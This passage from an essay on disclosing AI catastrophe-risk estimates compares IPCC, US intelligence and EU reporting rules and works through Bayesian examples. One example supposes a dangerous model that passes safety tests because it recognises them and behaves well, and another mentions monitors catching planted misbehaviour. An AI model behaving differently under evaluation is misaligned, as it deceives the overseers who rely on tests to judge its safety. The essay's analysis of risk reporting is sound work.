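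The IPCC rules, applied strictly, would keep most probabilities of AI catastrophe out of a report. They reserve stated probabilities for findings that deserve high or very high confidence. When scientists poorly understand the processes behind a quantity, the rules call for only phrases such as "limited evidence" and "low agreement". That is reasonable for a body that summarises settled science. It is less helpful to an official who must decide this year whether a $1 trillion policy is worth the money, and who will use some probability whether or not experts supply one. A forecaster could meet both needs by writing "5%, from limited evidence and with low agreement".

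ICD 203 is strongest on assumptions. ODNI tells analysts to separate information from assumptions and judgements, to state any assumption an argument depends on, and to explain what follows if it is wrong. It also tells them to assess alternative explanations, especially when an improbable event could have a large effect. The directive doesn't require a prior or a likelihood ratio, so an analyst could comply fully without giving readers enough to redo the calculation.

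The most relevant text for AI companies is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". The requirements for capability forecasts are stricter. Signatories also commit to estimating when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached so far, and to justifying the date with their assumptions and uncertainties.

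The chapter also has a good version of the item on what would change the estimate. Before releasing a model, a signatory must report why it considers the risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The signatory must also include a safety margin for problems such as tests that did not bring out a model's full ability, or a poor record for similar assessments. A company can meet these requirements in earnest without stating how probable it thinks the harm is.

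### What readers make of "unlikely"

When a forecaster uses a word such as "unlikely" instead of a number, readers supply their own number. The IPCC and the US intelligence agencies both assign probability ranges to such words, but their ranges differ. The table lists some sample probabilities and the standard term with the narrowest range that includes each one.

| Probability | IPCC term | ICD 203 term |
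|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Exceptionally unlikely | None |
| 3% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |
| 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 40% | About as likely as not | Unlikely |
| 60% | About as likely as not | Likely |

Neither scale suits the probabilities in dispute over AI. ICD 203's lowest band starts at 1%, above the median superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction. The IPCC's "exceptionally unlikely" covers everything below 1%, so a forecaster who says one in a billion and one who says 0.9% would use the same phrase, even though only the second should support a $50 billion policy that removes the whole risk.

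David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the text gave the numerical range next to the word.

Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that readers may also interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious the consequences seem. They cite an experiment by Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag, who tested science students and concluded that the IPCC's fixed terms could lead people to underestimate the probability of severe outcomes. For "a very unlikely catastrophe", the two findings imply opposite errors, one towards 50% and the other towards zero. Neither experiment was about AI, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger, and that uncertainty is a good reason to print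 the number.

Numbers also have framing effects. People react worse to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest giving both. The gap between percentages and odds in the public survey is a far more extreme framing effect. A cautious forecaster might write "5%, or 1 in 20, which leaves a 95% chance that it does not happen".

Confidence levels cause a separate confusion. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember "high" and "attack". The US intelligence directive ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But according to a research note from the US National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the levels, and agencies have used them inconsistently. The IPCC defines confidence in terms of evidence and agreement, but it allows different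 levels for the same combination of the two. A forecaster can avoid these problems by describing the evidence directly, for example "one test, which two other teams repeated, and no theory that links it to large-scale deaths".

### A developer's "low"

AI developers have reasons to describe risk in words rather than numbers, and the EU chapter permits this. Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to work with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. Even a long and careful safety case can conclude with a verbal description of the risk instead of a probability.

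A hypothetical report rates the risk from misalignment in a new model as "low" because testers saw no sabotage in 500 simulated tasks, automated monitors caught 95% of the misbehaviour that testers planted, and the model could not carry out long plans without help. Disclosing this evidence is valuable, but the report omits the event being forecast, the period, the prior and the likelihoods. Without them, the same evidence could support very different conclusions.

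The most important missing likelihood is the probability that a dangerous model would pass the tests. Suppose the prior probability that this model is dangerous is 2%, and a safe model would pass 99% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, passing lowers the probability of danger to 0.1%. If it would pass 70% of the time, because it usually recognises tests and behaves well, the probability falls only to 1.4%. Two readers who disagree about whether models can recognise tests will therefore reach estimates that differ by a factor of 14. The word "low" could describe either estimate, so a report that used it would not reveal the disagreement.

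A verbal rating hides changes between one model and the next. If the risk rises from 0.1% to 1%, a company can keep calling it "low". Readers also can't combine verbal ratings into a total risk. If a company releases five models a year, each with an independent 2% chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident is 9.6%. Readers can't work that out from five ratings of "low", so they can't debate whether it is acceptable.

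Murray and colleagues note that US aviation regulators require failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Because this limit is a number, engineers can check whether a design's estimated failure rate meets it. Murray and colleagues also object to words such as "significantly", since hardly any outcome could show that a prediction containing them was wrong. AI developers' numbers would be much less reliable than those of aircraft makers, who have millions of flights to learn from. Developers could still write "low, by which we mean between 0.1% and 1% over the first year of use", and say how a dangerous model would probably have done in the tests.

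### Objections

Full disclosure is a lot of work. Kruschke's worked example compares the star ratings of two films, and he calls its write-up "quite extensive" even though the question is simple. A forecaster who had to do this for every estimate would publish fewer estimates. How much to disclose should therefore depend on how the estimate is used. Someone who answers a survey can reasonably give only the event, the number and perhaps the prior. A ministry that cites an estimate to support a law should be able to produce the whole list, which fits on a page for a calculation as simple as this one. The EU chapter similarly ties the level of detail in reports to the size of the risk and lets smaller companies write less.

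A second complaint is that the numbers look more precise than they are. People in intelligence work have long had the same worry. According to a historical article from the CIA, the US Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting in January 1976 with percentages in two of its main series of reports. The agencies' current standard is a compromise that uses words to stand for ranges of probability.

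The objection about false precision has some force against the model disclosure, where "52%" looks like a measurement. Rounding the likelihoods to "about a half" and "about one in five" gives a ratio of 2.5 and an estimate of 4.9%, so the forecaster loses nothing by being vaguer. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that more complex models were worthwhile with so little data, because the added detail can give a false sense of accuracy. A ten-factor model with ten guessed probabilities doesn't deserve more trust than a two-factor one merely because its disclosure is longer. But leaving out the numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because readers can see how imprecise the estimate is from the range of 0.5% to 22% but not from the word "low".

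People with an agenda could also exploit the format. An advocate who wants to report 22% need only claim a prior of 10%, and a company that wants to report 0.5% can claim 0.2%. Either could run a dozen versions and publish the most convenient one. Kruschke acknowledges that his guidelines assume an honest analyst and are not designed to prevent selective reporting. Readers can also be selective, by quoting the top or bottom of the sensitivity range as if it were the finding.

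Disclosure can't stop any of this, but it does shift the argument to claims that other testers can assess. To reach 22% from a prior of 2%, the advocate would need a likelihood ratio of about 14, and so would have to claim that the test result had less than a 4% probability in a world without catastrophe. Forecasters can also deposit a dated prior with a third party before the test, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing it afterwards. For developers, independence matters more than format. Jackson and colleagues report the view that an organisation that provides services to a developer should not later audit it, and some participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outsiders to challenge them.

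The hardest objection to answer is that complete disclosure for a biological or cyber risk might show an attacker which step is the bottleneck and which safeguard fails most often. Workshop participants proposed tiered disclosure, in which the public gets the general findings and trusted technical bodies get the detailed scenarios and parameters. They thought a model's structure is often more useful to others than its raw values, which are more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

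For the 5% estimate, the public version could contain everything in the table except a description of the capability and how testers brought it out. Readers could still apply the likelihood ratio to their own priors, but they couldn't judge whether the likelihoods of 52% and 20% are sensible, and a company could hide embarrassing evidence by calling it hazardous. An outside evaluator with full access could help by publishing its own two likelihoods next to the company's. If the evaluator's ratio were 1.3 instead of 2.6, readers would learn that the secret part of the evidence was open to dispute without learning what it was.

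Companies may also keep quiet about dangers they haven't yet fixed because they fear lawsuits or bad press. Participants suggested safe-harbour rules, which would protect those who report a risk in good faith. The protection would have to be narrow, or it could shield a company that reported a danger and then did nothing about it.

Disclosures also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues propose keeping a running record of the assumptions behind each parameter, the evidence for each assumption and how much confidence it deserves, so that whoever maintains an estimate can see which parts a new event has undermined. Participants did not agree on how often to update, but they generally preferred to update after specific events rather than on a fixed schedule. Their examples were a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, a new capability test and the failure of a central assumption.

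For the 5% estimate, such a record could be very short. The forecaster might write that she assumes company safeguards will stay roughly as they are, that she is moderately confident they will, and that she would review the estimate if a major developer abandoned or greatly strengthened its safeguards. A reader who found the estimate two years later could then check whether that had happened before deciding to use it.
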